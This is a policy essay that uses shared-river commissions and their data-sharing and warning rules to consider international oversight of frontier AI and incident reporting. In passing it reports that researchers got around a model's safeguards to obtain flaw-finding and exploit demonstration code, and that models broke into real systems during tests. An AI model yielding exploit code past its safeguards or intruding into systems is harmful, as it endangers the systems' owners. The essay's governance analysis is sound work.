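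Commissions also seem to work better when their members are specialists. Tir and Stinnett describe a water authority on the Komati River in southern Africa whose success observers attribute to leaving most issues to technical experts. Engineers can argue about the height of a spillway without either government losing face. AI scientists could probably argue the same way about whether a hacking test was properly cut off from the internet, but not about whether a company should delay a profitable model.

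Dinar and colleagues studied the rules that commissions apply, using the Basins at Risk events for 1948 to 2001. They found more cooperation under treaties whose rules for dividing water were both specific and flexible. A promise of a fixed volume becomes impossible to keep in a dry year, while a percentage share adjusts to the flow. A vague promise to be fair creates new disputes. California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations is specific, like a fixed volume, but it will cover the wrong models if developers learn to do more with less computing. By analogy, a joint AI body might revise such a threshold every year by a rule that states agreed in advance.

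All these studies measure how governments treat each other, not whether the people downstream got more or cleaner water. Fan's study of dams measured harm but didn't look at river commissions in particular.

### The AI bodies that exist

Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Kenya and the European Commission, founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. China was not among them. The national institutes test models and compare methods. In 2025, members jointly tested two models in ten languages, including Swahili and Telugu. Anyone could download both models, so the testers needed no company's permission. They would need permission to test a hosted model, because neither the network nor most of its members can compel a developer to open its systems.

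The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, among them American and Chinese scientists, who assess evidence but don't prescribe policy. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The panel's work informs the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a conference open to all UN members, which first met in July 2026. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), 111 of the countries that took part had never joined any discussion on AI. Their participation is a gain for exposed states, but the Dialogue can only bring people together.

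### The bodies that governments propose

In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to explore creating an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. The 20 countries, which include Germany, Canada, Kenya and Moldova, are all exposed states. Neither the United States nor China had signed by 21 September.

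António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, made a similar request at the summit in Barbados on 23 November. He called for talks on an AI Risk Management Framework with common approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. According to Xinhua, he wants states to develop it within a year and to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to get it adopted.

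Britain hopes to use its 2027 G20 presidency to agree a Manchester Compact. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) lists the compact's subjects as human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The table sets these bodies against the five powers of river commissions. "Open" means that the proposal doesn't settle the point.

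| Body | Advise | Monitor | Inspect | Decide | Settle disputes | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI institutes | Yes | Joint tests | No | No | No | US a founder, China not |
| UN scientific panel | Yes | Reviews evidence | No | No | No | Scientists from both; US voted against |
| UN Global Dialogue | Discussion only | No | No | No | No | Open to both |
| Institution in the September call (proposed) | Yes | Through verification | Open | Sets standards, force open | Open | Neither had signed by 21 September |
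| Barbados framework (proposed) | Yes | Testing and evaluation | Open | Open | Open | Both could join as UN members |
| Manchester Compact (planned) | Open | Disclosure and independent checks | Open | Open | Open | Both belong to the G20 |

No existing body can inspect an AI developer or impose binding rules on anyone. States that share rivers are also far more willing to grant monitoring powers than enforcement powers. But enforcement was one of the two features that did best in Mitchell and Zawahri's study, and none of the three proposals includes it so far.

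Verification could follow the Indus model, with officials from an exposed state visiting a developer to examine the records of its safety tests. Anthropic reviewed its own records by itself after the 2026 break-ins. A milder option is for a trusted body to inspect the records and publish only its conclusions. Companies would accept this more easily because the records contain trade secrets. Either way, the inspectors would need the developer state's consent, and Pakistan's experience shows how quickly a state can withdraw it. A treaty could reduce this risk with an automatic penalty for refusing a visit, such as losing access to members' public contracts.

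### With or without the two developer states

The Water Network's *Designing Transboundary Agreements* recommends that every state on a river take part, but notes that partial coverage has worked where it included the key areas, as with the International Joint Commission (IJC). In AI the key areas are the United States and China, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes a growing gap between them. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. In September the American government told the UN that it rejected all efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

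Exposed states could still do a good deal without the states that build AI. They can pool experts, test any model that is on sale or free to download, and publish what they find. The UN panel's brief for the Barbados summit notes that models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. The countries where people speak these languages have more reason to test in them than developers do. A joint body of exposed states could advise and monitor, but it could not inspect.

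Exposed states might also deal with the companies directly. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral have promised shutdown mechanisms by signing a declaration launched by Emmanuel Macron, the French president (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). CeSIA, a French safety group, objects that the declaration lacks a means of enforcement. Macron told the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets, which would provide some enforcement. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants a similar condition of sale that would let her government cut off a company's models in an emergency. Like other limits on access, a cutoff wouldn't stop criminals abroad.

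A commission of the United States and China, with equal numbers from each side as in the IJC, might be easier to create than a worldwide one. The two can harm each other, as the United States and Canada can in the waters where the IJC has binding powers. Other states would have no seat, and the commission would have no duty to investigate harm that fell only on them. They could ask for a right to submit questions, as the Indigenous nations did over the selenium, but those nations waited about ten years.

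## What do riparian states tell each other, and does it help?

A joint commission can only work with what its members tell it. Mitchell and Zawahri linked treaty clauses on information exchange to fewer armed disputes and more successful negotiations, but such clauses help only if states follow them.

River states exchange routine data, such as daily readings of flow and rainfall. They also give notice of planned works, such as a new dam, and send emergency warnings when a flood or a spill is heading downstream. Each has a different drawback for the sender. Regular readings show the neighbours how its dam operators behave. Notice of a dam invites objections. A spill warning usually means admitting a failure while officials are still dealing with the emergency.

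### What treaties promise and what arrives

*Water resources data and information exchange in transboundary water treaties* (Gerlak, Lautze and Giordano, 2011) examined all available agreements on shared waters from 1900 to 2007. According to IISD (2013), there were 287, and most had some mechanism for exchanging data or information. The wording is often vague. The UN Watercourses Convention requires "regular" exchange but sets no frequency, and the Mekong River Commission's procedures require "timely" data.

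In 2019, Mukuyu, Lautze and colleagues surveyed the organisations that manage 25 shared river basins, including the Nile, the Rhine and the Mekong, to check what states actually send each other (*The Devil’s in the Details*, 2020).

| Information | Share of the 25 basins that exchange it |
|---|---|
| River flow | 76% |
| Acidity and salt content (measured by conductivity) | 44% |
| Nitrates | 36% |
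| Water stored behind dams | 36% |
| Groundwater levels | 32% |
| Water taken from rivers and lakes | 28% |
| Microbes | 24% |

Only 40% of the basins exchanged flow data at least daily, as flood forecasting requires. Most basins also did not exchange data on dam storage or water withdrawals, which would show most directly what an upstream state is doing to the river.

These results probably make data sharing in the world's shared basins look better than it is. Mukuyu and colleagues started with 286 basins but approached only those with a permanent secretariat, a mandate for the whole basin and a treaty that mentions data. They also relied on the secretariats' own answers.

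Detailed rules did not clearly help. Eight basins without a data-sharing protocol exchanged flow data at least daily, compared with two basins that had one. States may write protocols mainly where they already have trouble sharing, and some protocols require little. The Nile's interim procedures, for example, call for data only when a particular project needs them. More basins exchanged water quality data with a protocol (eight) than without one (five). These numbers are too small for either result to be firm.

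Online platforms looked more promising. Three of the four basins that relied on one exchanged flow data at least daily, compared with two of the nine that relied on email. But states that want daily data have a reason to build a platform, so the platform may result from their willingness to share.

The United Nations' 2018 reporting found data exchange in about 70% of shared basins, but sharing any water data once a year was enough to count. The UN's 2024 progress report found that 59% of the world's shared basin area was covered by a working arrangement, which requires a joint body, a common plan or goals, yearly contact and yearly data exchange.

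The survey did not cover notice of planned works. The dispute over Laos's Xayaburi dam, the first across the lower Mekong's main channel, shows that notice can change a project's design without stopping it. Laos notified Cambodia, Thailand and Vietnam in 2010 through the Mekong commission, whose rules allow six months for consultation. The four countries could not agree, and Laos started building in 2012, but it added to the dam's fish passages and sediment gates after its neighbours objected.

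States seem to share data most readily when somebody needs them. PreventionWeb's *Shared waters and data exchange* reports that data exchange between Mozambique and Zimbabwe has improved flood forecasts on the Pungwe. In a follow-up study, Mukuyu, Lautze and colleagues suggest that states could speed up exchange by focusing on data with an obvious practical use, and a CGIAR policy brief recommends starting with a short list of the most needed measurements.

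### China's readings for the Mekong

China controls the upper Mekong but is not a member of the Mekong River Commission. In 2002 it agreed to send the commission water level and rainfall readings from two stations in Yunnan province during the flood season, from 15 June to 15 October. The Yunjinghong station is on the main river, and the Man'an station is on a tributary. The readings give forecasters in northern Thailand and Laos some notice of high water.

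The terms widened slowly:

| From | Months covered | Readings |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 15 June to 15 October | Once a day |
| 2013 | 1 June to 31 October | Twice a day |
| November 2020 | All year | Twice a day |

China first shared data from the flood season, when both sides gain from forecasts and the readings reveal little about how it runs its dams. It took another eighteen years to share dry-season data, apart from a temporary exception during the 2010 drought. Yet a hydropower operator's choices matter most to farmers in the dry season, as Fan's study of night-time lights suggests.

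Even the 2020 agreement left out how much water the reservoirs hold. Yunjinghong is near the bottom of China's chain of dams, so its gauge measures water that has already left them. A Thai official can see that the river is low today but not whether the operators have enough water stored to raise it next week.

Another gap appeared soon after the change. On 5 January 2021 China told its neighbours that it was cutting the flow from the Jinghong dam to about 1,000 cubic metres a second for work on the electricity grid, but the river had begun to fall on 31 December. China gave a reason and an end date, which its neighbours would not otherwise have had, but fishers and boat operators needed them before the water dropped.

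### The Rhine after the Sandoz fire

On 1 November 1986 a warehouse belonging to the chemical company Sandoz caught fire near Basel. Water from the firefighting washed tonnes of pesticides and other chemicals into the Rhine, killing fish for hundreds of kilometres. A 1976 treaty already required the Rhine states to inform each other immediately of such accidents, but the routine for doing so was poor, and downstream governments complained that the Swiss alert came late.

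Tests of the river after the fire also found atrazine, a weedkiller. Another Basel company, Ciba-Geigy, then admitted that it had spilled about 400 litres the day before the fire. The spill might never have been discovered if nobody had been sampling the water.

The Rhine states improved their warning plan, which the river commission (ICPR) coordinates. Main warning centres from Basel to the Netherlands pass on standard messages. A "warning" means that a spill could damage water quality or the drinking-water supply. An "information" message covers smaller events that waterworks may want to know about. When a station detects a pollutant and nobody has reported a spill, a "search" message goes out so that officials upstream will look for the source.

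A computer model then estimates when the pollution will reach each place and how concentrated it will be. Scientists calibrated the model by releasing harmless dye into the river and timing its movement. Basel is roughly 700 kilometres upstream of the Dutch border, so water moving at a metre a second takes about eight days to reach the border. That gives Dutch waterworks time to close their intakes and use stored water.

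Joint measurement makes the system harder to cheat, because a company that hides a spill risks discovery at the next monitoring station. Switzerland and Germany share a station at Weil am Rhein, just below Basel, and Germany and the Netherlands work together at Bimmen and Lobith, on opposite banks near their border.

The Rhine did get cleaner, and Mukuyu and colleagues credit shared data with part of the improvement. The effect of warnings is hard to isolate because factories also built basins to catch contaminated firefighting water and cities built treatment plants. The case for the warning plan therefore rests more on its clear usefulness to waterworks than on any measured effect.

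### When data arrive late, selectively or not at all

The Rhine states were rich, friendly and tired of pollution, but elsewhere an upstream state may gain little from collecting data that mainly help its neighbours. Mukuyu and colleagues cite research that found large gaps in the flood warnings reaching Bangladesh from further up the Ganges. Nishat and Shams describe the Ganges countries as often hesitant to share data across borders in *Towards improved data and information exchange*.

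A state can also stop sending data when relations worsen. In 2017, during a military standoff with China in the Himalayas, India said that it had not received the flood-season readings that China normally sent from the Brahmaputra. China said that work on its stations had interrupted them. Bangladesh, further down the same river, said that it was still receiving data from China. China's explanation may have been true, but India could not check it, and the data stopped at a time when India had little trust in China.

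When measurements are poor, each side can believe its own account. Lake Victoria's level fell between 2000 and 2006, and nobody had good enough measurements to say how much was due to drought and how much to people releasing or using water. IWRA's *Embedding data-driven tools in transboundary water governance* (2025) describes how various actors exploited the uncertainty to spread rival explanations and avoid blame. One remedy is for both sides to use the same tool. On the Colorado, Mexico adapted a simulation that the United States had developed, and both countries used it in negotiations over shortages.

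Satellites can help states estimate river flows when a neighbour won't share its data. In April 2020 Eyes on Earth, an American research company, published a study that used satellite readings of ground wetness to estimate how much water should have reached Thailand. It concluded that China's dams had held back water in 2019 while the countries downstream suffered a severe drought. Chinese researchers replied that the upper basin had been dry too and that the dams ease droughts.

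If downstream states can monitor the river themselves, they may have less reason to bargain for data, and upstream states may feel less obliged to provide them. The lawyer Christina Leb asked in the title of a 2020 study whether duties to exchange information are still needed. But an upstream state also gains less from secrecy once outsiders can estimate its reservoir levels by satellite, and it may want to release its own figures in response. China agreed to provide year-round data about six months after the Eyes on Earth study. The timing is consistent with this second effect but doesn't prove it, because the lower Mekong states had been asking for such data for years.

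Satellites also miss a good deal. They can show that a reservoir is filling, but not what its operator plans to do the next day. While Ethiopia was filling its new dam on the Blue Nile, researchers used satellite data to forecast the water reaching Sudan because the two countries were not exchanging enough information. According to IWRA, these forecasts could not replace the ground measurements and open exchange of information that Sudan needed to run its own dams.

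### Who hears about an AI incident

The nearest thing to a Rhine warning in AI is a law that requires companies to report serious incidents. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk management by AI companies was still voluntary in early 2026, but a few jurisdictions had begun to require parts of it by law. The table compares two of these laws with an older Chinese rule on software flaws.

| Rule | What a company must report | Deadline | Recipient |
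|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Deaths, serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, and disruption of critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | "Critical safety incidents", such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority |
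| China's 2021 rules on software flaws | Security flaws that companies learn of in their own products | 2 days | China's industry ministry |

The EU's duty applies to the most powerful general-purpose models sold in Europe, and the law presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act says only that companies must report "without undue delay". The deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice, which companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, and Meta refused.

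So an American company can already have a legal duty to report an incident to a foreign authority. The EU imposed this duty without a treaty, as a condition of selling in its large market. It also gets something like notice of planned works, because a company must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold.

No state outside Europe has a right to these reports. Under the EU's AI Act, a company whose model shut down a hospital in Nairobi might have to tell EU authorities, but it would have no duty to tell Kenya. California's law lets its emergency office share reports with the state legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government. It does not mention foreign governments, and the public will see only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027. China's rules forbid anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw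 in a product to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

These laws also miss some of the events that matter most to exposed states. None of the companies whose models broke into real systems during tests in 2026 reported a death or injury, so California's definition probably didn't cover the break-ins. Europe's definition might, if regulators treat an unreleased model's break-in as a cybersecurity breach under the code. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, call for clear monitoring and reporting of incidents that arise after deployment. The 2026 break-ins happened before deployment, so even that rule would miss them unless it also covered testing.

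### The cryptography findings of December 2026

While testing unreleased models in the months before December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography keeps bank transfers, medical records and government messages private, and lets computers check identities. This was like finding a crack in a dam before it fails. Nobody had been hurt, so no incident law clearly applied.

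Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they promptly told the US government about the discoveries and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the dates of the discoveries. The table shows when others learned of the discoveries.

| Date | Event | Who learned |
|---|---|---|
| Not public | The companies report the weaknesses | The US government |
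| Not public, by 3 December | The United States passes on the discovery through classified channels | Britain |
| 2 December | US agencies warn of unspecified discoveries by AI companies | Everyone |
| 3 December | Britain confirms that the discovery is new and valid | Everyone |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge the discoveries | Everyone |

*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports the British account, which came from Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre. Whitehouse declined to name the algorithms and referred questions about who made the discovery to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency. By 6 December no other government had publicly confirmed a private briefing. Canada, Australia and New Zealand may well have had one, since they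 share intelligence with the United States and Britain, and all five jointly warned in June that AI would greatly strengthen hackers (Reuters, *‘Five Eyes’ intelligence alliance warns*, 2026). A government outside that group, such as Kenya's, apparently learned of the discovery from the news.

The public warning was hard to interpret. Reuters' *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'* (2026) quotes the NSA's description, but in a joint statement, the NSA and two other US bodies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". Two days earlier, Anthropic had published unrelated work on newer "post-quantum" cryptography, designed to resist quantum computers. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes cybersecurity experts struggling to tell how serious the threat was, and cryptocurrencies plunged. A standard message like those on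 the Rhine, giving the type of event, the systems at risk and the action to take, would have prevented some of this confusion.

How much the later warning harmed other countries depends on when the companies made the discoveries, and those dates are unknown. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt once they can. Every month before a government changes its encryption therefore adds a month of messages that someone may later read. Foreign governments lost a few weeks if the companies made the discoveries in November, and several months if they made them in the summer.

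Citizens of exposed states get some protection even if their governments do nothing. Whitehouse said about 70% of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, and that people who use reputable services and automatic updates will get the improvement. Automatic updates do little for a ministry's old custom software.

A foreign official who knows nothing about the mathematics can still learn something from how fast the two companies plan to act on it. Both brought their switch to post-quantum cryptography forward by several years, to the first half of 2027, while Britain kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for its highest-priority systems. Part of that gap exists because a technology company can replace its software faster than a health service can.

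There was a good case for telling one government first, because thieves and spies can use a weakness in encryption, and a secret shared with 190 governments would leak. River warnings rarely raise this problem, because news of a chemical spill doesn't help anyone poison the water. Anthropic had been more open about less dangerous findings. In July it published the attacks described in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which did not affect any system in use.

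But the NSA, the first recipient, collects foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, so it could use a weakness that another government doesn't know about to spy on that government. Nothing public suggests that it used the discoveries this way, and the faster replacement it called for would make that harder. Still, a government that learned of the discoveries later is relying on the good will of an agency that may be reading its messages.

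The United States also seems to hear about AI projects much earlier than other countries. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios report that the NSA oversees unreleased models in what resembles "a secret regulatory regime", and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. On a river, this would be like one state examining the plans for every dam and telling its neighbours only what it chose to.

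### A draft clause

Experience with shared rivers suggests what a data-sharing clause for AI could contain. The draft below is illustrative and does not come from any government or cited author. Its deadlines roughly match those in the European code and California's law.

| Question | Draft term |
|---|---|
| What must a developer state report? | *Incidents*, in which a frontier model from one of its companies enters a system abroad without permission, injures people or disrupts an essential service. *Hazards*, meaning discoveries that weaken protections in wide use abroad, even if nobody has exploited them. |
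| What starts the clock? | A company has good reason to suspect an incident or hazard. It need not have confirmed the cause. |
| How fast? | The company tells its government within 24 hours. The government sends a first notice within 72 hours, a fuller report within 15 days and an update every four weeks until the matter closes. |
| To whom? | For an incident, the contact office of each affected state, or of every member if nobody knows who is affected. For a hazard, all members at the same time. |
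| What if the source is unknown? | A state that finds an intrusion can send a search request. Developer states must have their companies check their records and answer within seven days. |
| Who checks? | A joint technical team, half of it from exposed states, examines a sample of company records every year, including periods with no reports. |
| What may a state withhold? | Methods of attack, trade secrets and victims' names. It may not withhold that the event happened, the type of system at risk or the recommended protection. |
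| When may it delay? | It may hold back a hazard notice for up to 30 days if the notice would help attackers. It must tell the joint team at once. |
| What if relations break down? | Incident and hazard notices continue during any dispute. |

The search request comes from the Rhine plan. Hugging Face could turn to the FBI when OpenAI's models entered its systems in July 2026, but a hospital in Chile in the same position would have had no obvious office to ask. A search request would be less useful against a thief who ran an open-weight model on private hardware.

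Checking periods with no reported incidents is just as important, because a company may not have looked for incidents, or may have missed one, as Anthropic did at first. The joint team would do the same job as the shared station at Weil am Rhein, but it would see less. The river carries every pollutant past the station, whether or not anyone reported it, while the team would see only the records a company had kept.

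The last term is meant for cases like the Brahmaputra, where China could cite work on its stations as the reason it sent no data. No wording can force a hostile government to send data, but this term would at least make failure to send it a clear breach.

Under the draft, the United States would have had to tell every member about the cryptographic weaknesses within 72 hours, or within about a month if it used the delay. The notice could have been as vague as the public warning of 2 December, which named no algorithm and advised a faster move to post-quantum standards. Rivals such as China would have received the notice, but they received the public warning anyway. The draft's real drawback is that attackers would learn sooner that a weakness existed, when fewer systems had changed their encryption. Companies would also have less time to prepare the replacement before panicked customers asked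 for it. Thirty days would be too short for some discoveries, so the joint team might need the power to extend the delay.

Developer states would benefit in return, because exposed states see crimes that the companies don't, such as the theft of Mexican government records, and the companies would learn from search requests how people misuse their models. That may not be enough to persuade the United States to open company records to foreign inspectors. The advice on river data is to start with a short list, so governments could begin with the terms on incidents and search requests and leave hazards, the most sensitive subject, until the contact offices have handled some real cases.

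## What happens when the upstream state is also the strongest?

A data-sharing clause does little if a developer state can ignore it without consequences, and the two developer states have the world's two largest economies and military budgets. Scholars use the term hydro-hegemony for control of a shared river by its most powerful state, whether or not that state is upstream.

### Position, power and capacity

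In *Hydro-hegemony* (2006), Mark Zeitoun and Jeroen Warner assess each state by its position on the river, its power (military, economic and diplomatic), and its capacity to exploit the water with dams, money and engineers. They compared Egypt on the Nile, Israel on the Jordan, and Turkey on the Tigris and Euphrates. Egypt, at the mouth of the Nile, and Turkey, at the source of the Tigris and Euphrates, both largely got their way. Zeitoun and Warner concluded that power counts for more than position.

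A strong state can control a river by force, for example by threatening war over a neighbour's dam. It can control negotiations by deciding what is discussed and who takes part. It can also persuade its neighbours that the existing division of the water is natural. For decades Egypt called its share of the Nile a historic right, and many outsiders repeated the phrase.

Warner, Mirumachi and colleagues (2017), several of whom had helped develop the hydro-hegemony framework, reviewed ten years of criticism of it in *Transboundary 'hydro-hegemony'*. The geographer Kathryn Furlong had objected that the framework treated each state as a single actor in full control of its territory. Warner and colleagues partly conceded this and pointed to later work on companies, banks and campaigners. One such study found that five trading companies controlled 80% of the world's agricultural trade, and with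 it the water used to grow the crops. Furlong's objection applies even more strongly to AI, because private companies build nearly all the models.

Other critics thought the framework made domination look permanent and always bad. Warner and colleagues replied that they had studied resistance by weaker states from early on, and that a dominant state can benefit its neighbours by paying for dams and diplomacy. They admitted that researchers had studied few such cases. Researchers also disagree about South Africa, which one study calls a benign leader on its shared rivers but whose influence Furlong considers harmful.

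Lopes made a third criticism, arguing that Spain and Portugal cooperate under European Union rules without either dominating the other. Warner and colleagues accept that some rivers have no clear hegemon. They also warn that the word can become shorthand for any use of power the writer dislikes.

The framework is still hard to test, because it gives no method for weighing an army against a treaty or a slogan before the outcome is known. It is more useful for showing where to look for control than for predicting who will win.

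### China, India and Ethiopia

On three rivers, an upstream state has recently got its way against its neighbours' wishes.

| River | Upstream state | Stronger state | Can the upstream state hold back much water? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mekong | China | China | Yes, especially in the dry season and near the border |
| Western rivers of the Indus | India | India | Little so far |
| Blue Nile | Ethiopia | Egypt, by a shrinking margin | Yes, about a year and a half of the river's flow |

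When Cambodia, Laos, Thailand and Vietnam founded the Mekong River Commission in 1995, China became only a "dialogue partner". The commission's rules on notice of new dams therefore don't bind China, which has built more than ten large dams on the main river.

In March 2016, during a severe drought, China released extra water from its Jinghong dam at Vietnam's request. About a week later it hosted the first summit of Lancang-Mekong Cooperation, a forum of all six states on the river, where it promised around $10 billion in loans and credit. The forum covers trade, farming and transport as well as water, so a government may worry that complaining about China's dams would put its loans at risk.

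China has not needed force on the Mekong. The water it released in 2016 helped farmers, but this was a favour that China was free to refuse next time. Chinese financing also makes it harder for the downstream states to act together. In April 2025 Cambodia signed a financing deal with China for the Funan Techo canal, which Vietnam fears will reduce the water reaching its delta.

India has less control over Pakistan's water than its strength would suggest. In April 2025 it suspended the Indus Waters Treaty and said the suspension would last until Pakistan gave up support for cross-border terrorism. Pakistan denied any part in the attack that prompted the suspension and said that diverting its water would be an act of war. The two countries fought for four days in May, and the ceasefire did not restore the treaty.

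India could not stop the rivers. The treaty lets it build 3.6 million acre-feet of storage on the western rivers, which carry about 135 million acre-feet a year, and it has built much less. Even the full amount would hold less than 3% of the yearly flow. But farmers also depend on when the water arrives. In early May 2025, Indian operators emptied and refilled reservoirs on the Chenab without the usual notice, and the flow into Pakistan dropped sharply for several days.

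The court of arbitration had already ruled that the suspension did not end its authority. In August 2025 it held that India must let the western rivers flow for Pakistan's unrestricted use. India rejected both rulings. Its home minister, Amit Shah, had already said that India would never restore the treaty and would carry the water to Rajasthan by canal. That August, India warned Pakistan of floods on humanitarian grounds, through its embassy rather than the Permanent Indus Commission. Early in 2026 the court asked India for the operating logs of two power stations, but India still did not take part in the proceedings.

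So far, Pakistan has lost information and predictability more than water. That could change as India builds new dams and canals, which would give it the capacity it now lacks to withhold more water. India is itself downstream of China, which began building a huge hydroelectric project on the Brahmaputra in Tibet in July 2025. India wants China to provide the kind of notice and data that India now withholds from Pakistan.

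Ethiopia, though weaker than Egypt, eventually made use of its upstream position. Its highlands supply most of the water that reaches Egypt, but for decades it could do little with this advantage because Egypt had the stronger army and more influence with international lenders, who were reluctant to finance a dam that Egypt opposed.

Ethiopia began the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam in April 2011, two months after protests brought down Egypt's president. Warner and colleagues describe Ethiopia as taking advantage of Egypt's collapse and its own growing influence. Ethiopia raised the money for the dam at home, about 91% through state banks and the rest from bonds and gifts by ordinary citizens. Chinese lenders financed power lines. Egypt took the dispute to the UN Security Council, and the United States suspended some aid to Ethiopia in 2020. Ethiopia started filling the reservoir that year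 without an agreement and inaugurated the dam in September 2025.

Egypt still has ways to respond. In January 2026 President Trump offered to restart American mediation, and Egypt has built closer military ties with Somalia, Ethiopia's neighbour. But the reservoir is full, so diplomacy can now affect only how Ethiopia runs the dam.

Ethiopia was always upstream and lacked only the capacity to exploit that position. Exposed states have no such advantage in AI, because a state becomes upstream only by building frontier models. The United States already has the position, the power and the capacity, and it used them in June 2026.

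### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations, for defending computer systems. The US government intervened three days later.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an order on AI oversight, with voluntary government checks of advanced models for up to 30 days before release |
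| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic shuts them down for everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to a small group only |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide, while Mythos 5 returns only for approved American organisations |

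Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order that covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too.

The letter cited national security but gave no details, so the public account of the reasons comes mostly from Anthropic, which was a party to the dispute. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested eight other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and says all of them could write the same demonstration.

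If that is right, the order kept foreigners from doing something they could do with a Chinese model. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more requests that are harmless. It also promised the government earlier access to powerful models and their safeguards, advance copies of its threat reports, and computing power for tests.

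OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the government's intervention as a request. OpenAI limited the model to partners whose names it had shared with the government, but objected to such a process becoming the long-term default. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that there were 20 partners, citing Bloomberg. According to Winter-Levy's *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), the government barred a public release and later removed the restriction. The difference between a request and a ban may have mattered little to OpenAI, which had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

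Foreign leaders objected within days. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney said the restrictions showed the danger of relying on a few American providers (Fortune, 2026). The European Commission said the controls should not discriminate (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). Its technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*, 2026).

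The order then overshadowed AI discussions at the G7 summit in France. Macron welcomed the American recognition that frontier models could be dangerous, but called the response "strictly nationalist", according to the radio station WOKV. The German broadcaster DW reported that Britain asked for an exemption and did not get one, although its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. Leaders also discussed giving "trusted partners" access to advanced American models, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

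In the river framework, the order was force, and the talk of trusted partners was a move to bargaining, with Washington deciding whom to trust. Washington had some of that control before the order. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that Washington had opposed wider access to Mythos on security grounds. Anthropic had still managed to extend Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries in early June. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) reported that the model came back only for American organisations. Anthropic said it was working with the government to restore access for its partners abroad.

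Unlike closing a dam, the cut-off also hurt people upstream. American customers lost access to the models, and an American company lost sales. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the government lifted the controls after 18 days. These losses may have shortened the episode, although Anthropic's concessions could also explain it. If a company learns to verify nationality, the next such order would hurt the United States much less, because only foreigners would lose access.

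### What exposed states can do

Winter-Levy thinks the best strategy depends on how fast frontier AI progresses and how far the best models are ahead of cheap alternatives, a gap Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium". If progress is fast and the gap is large, the United States will have the motive and the means to restrict its best models. An exposed state would then need something the United States can't easily replace.

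Winter-Levy's most robust recommendation is to hold a supply-chain chokepoint, which is useful in almost every future and most useful in the dangerous ones. The Netherlands has one in ASML's machines, and Taiwan has one in TSMC's factories. Most countries would have to create one, which can take decades. Winter-Levy traces Taiwan's position to investments in the early 1980s.

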